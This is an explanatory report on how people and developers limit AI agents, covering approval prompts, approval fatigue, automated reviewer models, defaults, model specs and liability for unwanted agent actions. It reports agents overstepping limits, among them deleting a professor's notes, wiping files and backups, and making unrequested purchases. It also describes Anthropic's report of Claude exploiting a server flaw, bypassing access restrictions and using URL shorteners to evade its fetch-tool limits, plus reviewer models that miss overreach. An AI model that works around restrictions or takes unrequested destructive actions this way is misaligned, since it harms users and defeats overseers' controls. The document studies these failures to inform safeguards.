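An agent's request for approval can look harmless because the problem comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's rule.

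Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
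| The details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better prompts seem to help a good deal, but it is uncertain whether the summary works better than the log. After adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. The two simpler prompts also left out the user's rule, which may be largely why they did worse. This is a reason to write rules down even when relying on prompts, since a prompt can then show the rule beside the action that might break it.

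Even the best design let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and it took twice as long as the shortest prompt. Approving the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day would take about ten minutes at 33 seconds each. The summary also requires software that can trace what went into the file. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2% of the violations it was supposed to find.

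Showing people more of the agent's work is not a complete solution. According to Hossain and colleagues, the display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. One thought that following it closely defeated the purpose of using an agent.

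### How often people approve

Claude Code provides the most data on real approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates don't show that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. They may have rejected plans because they wanted a different design rather than because they saw a danger, but they were at least reading them.

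In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. In each session, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after at least 50 prompts.

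The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many of them. But about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it, so fatigue from earlier prompts in the session can explain only a small part of the failure. The testers had none of their own files at risk and may have assumed the environment was safe. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click.

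Many users turn off approval prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts disabled, and 62% of users had at some point disabled them or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

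More experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users seem to replace step-by-step approval with watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. Anthropic suggests that they come to trust the agent, but acknowledges that some may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

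All of these usage figures come from a developer studying its own product, and its users are mostly technical. Even outside Claude Code, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls agents make through Anthropic's public API. People who can't read a shell command would probably do no better with the same prompts, but they might do better with fewer prompts in plain language.

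### A model of limited attention

If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of prompts, *ℓ*, reaches a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per prompt until it reaches 20%:

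*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Suppose the capacity is 25 and an agent takes 100 actions, of which the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th are dangerous. If the user has to approve all 100, the chances of catching the dangerous ones are 100%, 70%, 30% and 20%, so on average 1.8 of the four get through. Now suppose a filter shows the user only 25 actions, including three of the dangerous ones. The user catches all three, and only the one the filter missed gets through. Fewer prompts are safer here only because the filter included three of the four dangerous actions. If it had missed two, asking about every action would have been slightly safer.

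Turan ran a similar simulation on 125 hand-labelled coding actions, most of them dangerous. When the simulated reviewer had a capacity of 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% at the best setting, which asked about 64% of the actions. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people catch fewer dangerous commands over time, but not that they catch all of them at first, since its testers caught about 17% early on. If attention starts that low, showing fewer prompts will not help much unless the remaining ones are also easier to judge.

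It is also hard to say which actions the filter should select. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87. Real users may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers did, but a single filter is unlikely to suit all of them.

### Approving a plan

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask the user about a plan before the agent starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how users delegated the work and how closely they were involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But once a problematic action was visible, these strategies did not improve users' success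 at stopping it by nearly as much.

So planning seems to help mainly by preventing bad actions from coming up. In interviews and other qualitative evidence, Chen and colleagues found that whether users intervened depended partly on recognising that a risky moment needed their judgement. A stop button is therefore of little use to users who don't notice a problem.

A plan is easier to judge than a standing rule because it covers one job, and reviewing it takes less attention than approving every step. But a plan can only include the actions the agent predicts it will take. The developer whose agent deleted 48,000 files would probably have approved a plan to rebuild the test environment, because the danger came from links that neither the developer nor the agent seems to have accounted for.

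### Automated review by a second model

A second model can answer the approval prompts instead of the user. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps, which presumably have many more non-technical users, but the published safety data covers only Claude Code.

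Auto mode skips review for edits inside the project folder and for low-risk actions such as reading files. The second model reviews the rest. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because those could persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders only those. When the second model blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

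Written limits still matter under this arrangement because the reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and can use a sentence such as "don't delete anything" as evidence.

In March, Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance by treating a vague request to clean up some code as permission for a destructive change. So the reviewer, like the agent, sometimes misjudges what a user has authorised.

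In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed six that they refused. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the reviewer was better than constant prompts but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. The reviewer was also compared with testers who were mostly not paying attention. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

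Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

Automated review makes it harder for users to know what it decides for them. They get no request when the reviewer allows an action, and if they aren't watching, they may never learn that the agent tried something dangerous before finding another route. Anthropic lets users list and edit the more than 20 default rules, but they have to type a command and understand software development terms. However, a user who approves 97% of prompts without reading them also knows little about what the agent is doing.

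### When to ask

Approval prompts work better than written rules for actions that the user did not foresee but will recognise as wrong when they see them. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, for example, the students could have judged the email to the professor by reading the draft. Prompts also work better for a first payment to an unfamiliar company or the permanent deletion of a folder of photos, if the prompt names the company or shows the photos. These actions are rare enough for people to read each request and serious enough to justify the interruption.

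If the user already knows they would always refuse an action, an enforced ban is better than an approval prompt. The ban works every time, whereas each prompt gives the user another chance to approve the action by mistake. Routine actions that are easy to undo, such as moving a message to a folder, don't need a prompt either, because prompts use up attention that the user may need later.

A prompt also adds little when the user can't tell what the action will do. For example, most people would have approved the clean-up script that deleted the 48,000 files, so the files would still have been lost and the log would have recorded the user's consent.

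## What do developers' defaults protect that users' rules do not?

Users need foresight to write effective rules and attention to respond well to approval prompts. In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Claude a task that seemed to require neither. He asked it to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes, then went to lunch. By the time he came back, Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*.

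Hardly anyone would add "and don't delete my syllabus" to a request about page numbers. A limit that protects someone in Baude's position has to exist before he types anything, so it must come from the developer or from another company whose services he uses.

### How Baude got his files back

The press accounts rely on Baude's posts, which included a screenshot of Claude's message. According to a Chinese report, 新浪网's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted the syllabus and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes. Claude disclosed the deletion before Baude noticed it and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted Claude to try.

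According to the Chinese version of the message, the files had not yet been restored, but according to the Polish version in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), they could not be restored. The Chinese wording fits the outcome better because Baude recovered everything through Dropbox.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that he used Dropbox's version history, which keeps earlier copies of files, and that Claude could not have touched it. The second claim is uncertain. Cross acknowledges that neither the model nor the interface is public, and Claude's offer to attempt the recovery suggests that it may have had some access to Dropbox, though models sometimes offer to do things they can't do. Either way, Claude's deletion did not destroy the copies that Dropbox kept.

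Other limits might have prevented the deletion. If Claude could have opened only the files it needed, the syllabus would have been safe, but the notes might not have been, because Baude may have wanted the 2023 notes updated. Letting Claude edit files but not delete them would have protected both, unless it saved an empty document over one. An approval prompt would have held the deletion until after lunch, when Baude would probably have recognised the name of his own syllabus.

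### What can be in place before the user writes anything

Six kinds of protection can apply before a user sets any limit. Products differ, so the last column of the table shows only the typical case.

| Protection | What it can prevent | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Harmful or unrequested actions that nobody wrote a rule about | No, but the user can authorise many actions that the model would otherwise avoid |
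| The developer's prompt | Mistakes the developer expects in a particular product | The user usually can't edit it, but a contrary request may override it |
| Default permissions | Certain kinds of action running without approval | Usually yes |
| A sandbox | Changes outside chosen files or sites | Often yes on the user's own computer, but rarely when the agent runs on the developer's |
| A spending cap | Losses above a fixed amount | The account holder can usually raise it |
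| Undo, version history and backups | Permanent loss of files | Usually yes, and an agent with the same access may be able to as well |

The agent's training and the developer's prompt are only advisory, whereas software enforces permissions, sandboxes and caps. Backups don't stop the agent from doing anything.

### Limits trained into the model

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement in situations that people's instructions don't cover. That would include a request about page numbers that doesn't mention deletion.

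The Spec also covers side effects, changes the task did not call for, such as the loss of a syllabus. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI wrote that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The October revision changed the guidance on controlling side effects and telling the user about them, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

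Anthropic's equivalent for Claude is a constitution, which discusses how Claude should help three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Under it, Claude should weigh how severe a possible harm would be, including whether anyone could reverse it. A model that applied this well would hesitate before deleting a syllabus but not before correcting a page number.

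Users can't remove the outer limits on a model's behavior. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets these limits, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it subject to both. The limits don't include most of what would have helped Baude, though, because people are free to delete their own files. The model only has to assume that a user who hasn't asked for a deletion doesn't want one.

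These documents state the companies' aims, and the models fall short of them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe of OpenAI call the Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. When OpenAI published the October revision, the company said that current models did not yet fully reflect it and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. Agents overreached in about a fifth of AuthorizationBench runs, which gives some idea of the shortfall because they had to rely mostly on what they had learned in training.

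### Sandboxes, caps and backups

A sandbox can protect files that neither the user nor the agent has thought about. In the September incident, a sandbox that allowed changes only inside the test folder would have saved the 48,000 files if it had checked where each file was really stored. A check on the path alone might have missed the Windows junctions, as the agent did.

A sandbox does not restrict what an agent does inside the folder it is permitted to use. In a task that Qu and colleagues gave to Claude Code, the folder to be tidied held the only copy of the live system's passwords.

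Spending caps are even less selective, because they limit how much an agent can lose without distinguishing good purchases from bad ones. Suppose a participant in Yan's study had set a $40 daily cap. The agent could have bought the unwanted insurance and lounge pass for $37, and the cap would then have blocked the $35 ride to the airport. Caps are more useful against rare, large losses, such as those from an agent that keeps placing the same order. They also work better when set on a prepaid card or at the bank than in the agent's own software, where starting a new session can reset the total.

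A backup helps even when every other limit has failed, but only if the agent can't destroy it. Cross mentions an agent in the coding tool Cursor that reportedly deleted a company's live data and its backups after finding an access token while working on something else. Making the backup can also go wrong. An August 2026 Tom's Hardware headline, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, concerns an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary copy. Cross recommends keeping a history that nobody can alter, outside the agent's reach.

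Backups also protect only what can be restored. Baude could restore a syllabus, but the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study could not have unsent the email to their professor, and a backup cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a stranger. A limit on messages, payments or disclosures therefore has to stop the action before it happens. Some products can briefly delay such actions, as email programs do when they offer to undo sending, but this helps only if somebody checks during the delay.

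### Do people keep the defaults they are given?

Defaults protect only the people who leave them on, and research on other kinds of choice suggests that many people do. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. In the end, 42% were donors when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. The non-donor default therefore seems to have kept many people from a choice they would otherwise have made. The choice was hypothetical, and changing the default took almost no effort.

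Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults in a 2019 meta-analysis, *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 75%. The effect varied widely between studies and tended to be stronger when people could take the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. Both could apply to a new agent, because a user with no technical training has good reason to think the developer chose sensible settings.

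The evidence on agents is less reassuring. Anthropic's figures show that most Claude Code users have at some point turned off its default approval prompts, at least for shell commands. The figures cover behaviour under only one default, so they can't show how much difference that default made.

The two bodies of evidence may be compatible. An organ donor who keeps the default never hears about it again, whereas an approval prompt interrupts people repeatedly, and each interruption gives them another reason to turn it off. A sandbox or a version history goes unnoticed until it is needed. If annoyance drives people to change settings, they should leave these protections on longer than prompts. It would also make sense for developers to keep the controls separate, so that a user who is tired of prompts doesn't remove the sandbox as well.

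Inertia preserves bad defaults too. Anyone who kept OpenClaw's settings of May 2026 kept very little protection.

### What a developer cannot decide for everyone

Defaults suit limits that nearly everyone wants, such as one that keeps an agent from losing a syllabus. No developer could know about one household's nut allergy, so a rule the user writes is still the obvious tool for personal limits like that.

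Even on common matters, one setting won't suit every user. Nearly everyone who saw the prompt in Yan's study let the agent phone the airport, but they split on whether it should buy insurance. Some users will be frustrated if a developer sets the agent never to make such purchases, and others will pay for things they didn't want if it always makes them.

Protective defaults also get in the way of legitimate work. Someone with a full disk may want an agent to delete thousands of files, and a default ban on deletion would stop the agent from doing that job until the user lifted it. If a single switch controls the ban for all deletions, the user may forget to turn the ban back on, and will then have no protection the next time they ask for something like page numbers.

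Making an action reversible avoids some of this conflict. If the software moves "deleted" files to a holding folder for thirty days, the agent can clear the inbox or the project and the user can still retrieve a file. A holding folder requires much less agreement about what people want than a ban does, since few people object to being able to change their minds. But it uses storage, and it won't satisfy someone who needs a confidential file gone immediately.

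### When the user contradicts the developer's prompt

Developers write standing rules in the system prompt, and models are supposed to follow them over conflicting user instructions. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI conference paper that first appeared in February 2025, tested whether six models did so.

The researchers combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. They tested each instruction in a pair as the developer's, with the other as the user's, and a program checked which instruction the model had obeyed. In one version, the system prompt added that the model must always follow the developer's instruction. The table shows the results for the shorter prompts.

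| Model | Followed an instruction when nothing conflicted | Followed the developer over the user | The same, with added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

The models followed the instructions well enough one at a time, but they usually did not follow the developer's instruction once the user contradicted it. Without added emphasis, they pointed out the conflict in only 0.1% to 20.3% of responses.

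Other signs of rank had more influence than the developer's role. Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. When GPT-4o mini satisfied exactly one of them, it followed the chief executive's 70.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the developer's instruction in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that models learn about human authority from the huge amount of text in their early training, and that later training on the roles of developer and user has a weaker effect.

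When neither instruction had priority, all six models also tended to leave out words that one instruction required and the other forbade. The prohibition therefore had an advantage whoever wrote it, perhaps only because leaving out an arbitrary word is easier than fitting it in.

These percentages are probably out of date, since the models are from 2024 and developers have replaced them several times. Geng and colleagues tested single messages about format, not safety rules or agents' actions. It is also debatable whether obeying the user was a mistake, since someone who asks for a short answer presumably wants one, and a developer's preference for ten sentences does little to protect anyone.

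The experiment tested conflicting instructions, but Baude's request didn't conflict with anything. If the system prompt had told Claude not to delete files without being asked, nothing he wrote would have contradicted it. The danger is greater when a user writes something loose, such as "clean all this up", and the model treats it as permission to override the developer's rule. Anthropic's automated reviewer sometimes made a similar mistake about consent.

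### Unintended actions on real websites

Developers also fail to state limits when they themselves give agents work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of action that Claude took against its developers' intentions. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the cases involved sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the practical impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier that year.

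The tasks were ordinary ones such as web searches, form-filling and data collection, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most cases Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark did much the same when a rule would have kept them from finishing a task.

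Anthropic thought that clearer instructions specifying the target, the permitted actions and the off-limits parts of the network might have prevented some of the failures. It is hard to expect end users to include these details when the people who build the model left them out. Anthropic also acknowledged that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, and said it therefore relies on several layers of protection, including training and classifiers. The report describes examples, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

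Enforced limits can also have gaps. The fetching tool already had restrictions, but Claude used URL shorteners to get around them. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This blocks every route to a real website, including those nobody has thought of, but it also rules out any evaluation that needs the live web.

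## Who should be responsible for an agent's limits?

Developers and users both leave gaps in the limits they set, so people disagree about who should be responsible for those limits. The question is hard to discuss because "responsible" can mean deciding the limit, enforcing it, or paying for losses when it fails, and different people can do each. For example, a parent may set a £20 weekly spending limit on a child's prepaid card, and the card company then blocks anything above that. If the block fails, the parent will expect the company to cover the difference, even though the company didn't choose the amount.

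Much of the dispute about agents comes from treating the choice of limits and liability for breaches as one responsibility. "Users should be responsible for their agents" could mean that users should choose the limits on their own money and data, which few people would deny. It could also mean that users should pay when an agent ignores those limits, which is far more controversial and doesn't follow from the right to choose.

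Suppose a user asks an agent to compare vacuum cleaners and adds "don't buy anything". The agent has her credit card details from ordering her groceries last week, and it uses them to buy a vacuum cleaner for $180. She decided on the limit and stated it clearly, but no software enforced it. She pays for the vacuum cleaner unless the shop, the bank or the agent's developer takes the loss.

### The case for users

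Users know things about their own lives that developers can't. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner give the example of a product-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would stop one user from booking through a specialist travel service, but would still let the agent share the details of another user who never wants them shared. Users may also have a right to set limits themselves, because the money and data are theirs, and a developer that fixed every limit would be making decisions that people normally make for themselves.

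A platform's defaults may also serve the platform. A company that earns commission on purchases has a reason to make buying easy. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes that an agent may use confidential information to create marketing content or train new models when the user asked for neither. Strict defaults can be self-serving too. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase said it was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026). Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, cited security, which is plausible, but a block also keeps customers in the bank's own app.

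These are good arguments for letting users decide. Some banks go further and expect users to pay. In November, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). The best argument for this is that the customer chose the agent and gave it access, and the bank took no part in either decision. Kolt quotes a similar principle from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. Under that principle, someone who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences.

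In the vacuum cleaner case, the user knew what she wanted and used her right to decide. Arguments about context and autonomy therefore support enforcing her instruction, but not charging her when enforcement fails. The argument from choice does support charging her, but it is a better defense for the bank than for the developer. The developer chose to let the agent use stored cards and can test how often the agent ignores an instruction like hers, which she can't easily do.

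### The case for developers and platforms

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent an accident whenever prevention would cost less than the accident itself.

Developers often seem to fit this description. They know which of an agent's tools can spend money, they can add a check to those tools, and one repair protects every user. In an example with invented figures, one user in 100 loses $50 each year to an unwanted purchase. For $200,000 a year, the developer can run a payment check that stops 80% of these purchases. Alternatively, each user can stop all of their own unwanted purchases by watching the agent's orders for 15 minutes a year, time worth $3.

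| | Developer with a million users | Developer with 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Losses if nobody does anything | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| Payment check, plus the remaining losses | $300,000 | $200,500 |
| Every user watches the orders | $3,000,000 | $15,000 |

With a million users, the check is the cheapest option. But if users bore the losses, the developer would save $200,000 by omitting the check, at least until customers started to leave. With 5,000 users, it is cheapest to do nothing and compensate the 50 people who lose money.

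Kolt proposes a related test based on each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. The relevant factors include who has the safety test results, who can change the agent's design, and who has the technical skill and money. On each point, most developers are better placed than an ordinary shopper. At a payments conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney likewise said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

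The calculation depends on the developer being able to recognise an unwanted purchase. The developer can do this if the user wrote "don't buy anything", but not if she wrote "don't buy anything my sister would hate". In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The user is usually best placed to do so when the prohibition is a matter of taste.

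"The developer" may also be several companies. One trains the model, another builds the product and a third supplies the payment tool, and each can blame the others. Legal scholars call this the problem of many hands. The simplest solution for the user would be to claim compensation from the company that sold her the agent, which could then recover the money from its suppliers.

### Careless users and small developers

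One objection to making developers pay is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A user who expects a refund may stop reading approval prompts, and a dishonest user who regrets a purchase may claim to have forbidden it.

Users' care seems to prevent fewer unwanted purchases than one might hope, since the people in Yan's study approved many purchases that nobody had asked for (though with imaginary money). Even if developers gave refunds, users would have some reason to be careful, because a refund doesn't make up for the time and trouble of getting it. Developers could also charge a small excess, as insurers do, and pay only if the user had stated the limit before the purchase. The agent's log should contain that statement, which makes a false claim easier to detect than in a dispute about what someone told a human assistant.

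Developers also face moral hazard, because they have less reason to prevent losses if users bear them. Kolt quotes a warning that a naive use of agency law would make this problem worse. Under that law, the less control people have over an agent, the less likely they are to be liable for it, so companies could avoid liability by failing to control their programs.

Another objection is that liability would drive out small developers and leave the market to a few large companies. This objection is much stronger against compulsory safeguards than against liability for losses. In the example above, paying for losses costs either developer 50 cents per user. The large developer can reduce this to 30 cents by adding the check, which gives it a modest advantage. A law requiring every developer to build the check would cost the small one about $40 per user.

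However, averages don't show the risk of a single large loss. One mistaken transfer of $40,000 could ruin a company with 5,000 users. Such a company could buy insurance, or rely on a payment company's checks instead of building its own. If it can do neither, it probably shouldn't let its agent move people's money.

Agency law expects more of agents with special skills. Kolt warns that if a similar rule held specialised software agents to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might avoid building them and leave them to companies with fewer resources, whose products could be less safe.

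### Dividing the work

Miriam Buiten, a scholar of law and economics whom Kolt cites, argues that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. One way to share responsibility more generally is for developers to set default limits on irreversible harm and guarantee that the user's own limits hold, while users decide on personal preferences.

In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. According to Hong, customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. Customers chose their investments, and the bank ruled out the worst losses without relying on anyone to write a prohibition.

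The table shows who would pay under each of the three positions in four versions of the vacuum cleaner case. The middle column shows the strictest form of the developer position, in which the developer pays for any purchase the user didn't want.

| What happened | Users responsible | Developers responsible | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrote "don't buy anything" and the agent ignored it | She pays | The developer pays | The developer pays |
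| She wrote "don't spend too much" and it spent $180 | She pays | The developer pays | She probably pays, unless the agent should have asked what she meant |
| She forbade purchases, then approved a prompt showing the item and price | She pays | The developer pays | She pays |
| She didn't mention spending | She pays | The developer pays | The developer pays if the agent should have asked before buying |

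The division gives the most sensible answers here because it distinguishes a user who stated a clear limit from one who changed her mind. It also needs the most judgement, since the second row depends on how a reasonable agent would read a vague instruction. Human agents already face this standard under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law. They must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes have to ask for clarification.

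The last row depends on what counts as irreversible. The user can probably return a vacuum cleaner, so a developer might argue that purchases need no default limit. Disclosures are more clearly irreversible, because the recipient can't be made to forget the information. *How Agents Ask for Permission* cites a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

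Developers also can't guarantee that they will enforce every limit, because software can't reliably check a rule such as "don't buy anything I'd regret". If developers had to pay only when an agent broke a limit they had agreed to enforce, they could save money by calling every limit advisory. This division of responsibility would therefore need a minimum set of limits that every product must enforce on request, such as bans on spending, deleting, sending messages and sharing particular files. For any other limit, the product would have to tell users that it could not promise to follow it.

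### When an agent exceeds its authority

Agency law has long dealt with human agents who ignore instructions. Suppose the user had sent a human assistant to look at vacuum cleaners and told him not to buy one. As Kolt explains, agents must follow lawful instructions and act only within their authority, so the assistant would have breached his duty by buying one.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law also covers third parties, such as the shop, and that disputes with them depend on what they know about the relationship. If the user had often let the assistant buy things there on her account, the shop could reasonably have believed he still had permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority. She might then have to pay the shop despite her private instruction, but she could recover the money from the assistant.

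With a software agent, the shop can still argue that it reasonably relied on the order. But the user can't recover the money from the agent, because software owns nothing and she can't sue it. The developer is the obvious substitute, but agency law doesn't automatically give her a claim against the developer. Kolt uses agency law as a source of principles and doesn't argue that it applies directly to AI agents. Agency law also represents only one legal tradition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of proposals for governing agents, observes that writers rely heavily on the common law and leave out civil, religious and customary law.

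### American law on automated purchases

Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each action, so it covers modern AI agents even though its drafters had much simpler programs in mind. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. A user therefore can't escape a purchase just by showing that she never saw the order.

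Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes, but it was written for people dealing with someone else's agent rather than instructing their own. Arizona Legislature's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page could use this rule if the page offered no confirmation step. They would have to notify the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of change or error* makes clear that the shop can't remove this right through its terms.

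Section 10 doesn't seem to help the user in the vacuum cleaner case, because she made no error and the program that went wrong was her own. She would have to rely on other law, such as the law of mistake. Under the Act's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. That made sense for a program that reordered stock when supplies ran low, but it is less convincing for an agent that received a clear instruction and did the opposite.

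Her other option is to dispute the charge, and her protection then depends on how she paid. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The shop or bank could reply that she gave the agent the card details herself. The rule for debit cards and bank transfers is less favourable, because it generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if it was made by someone the customer gave the card or password to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission.

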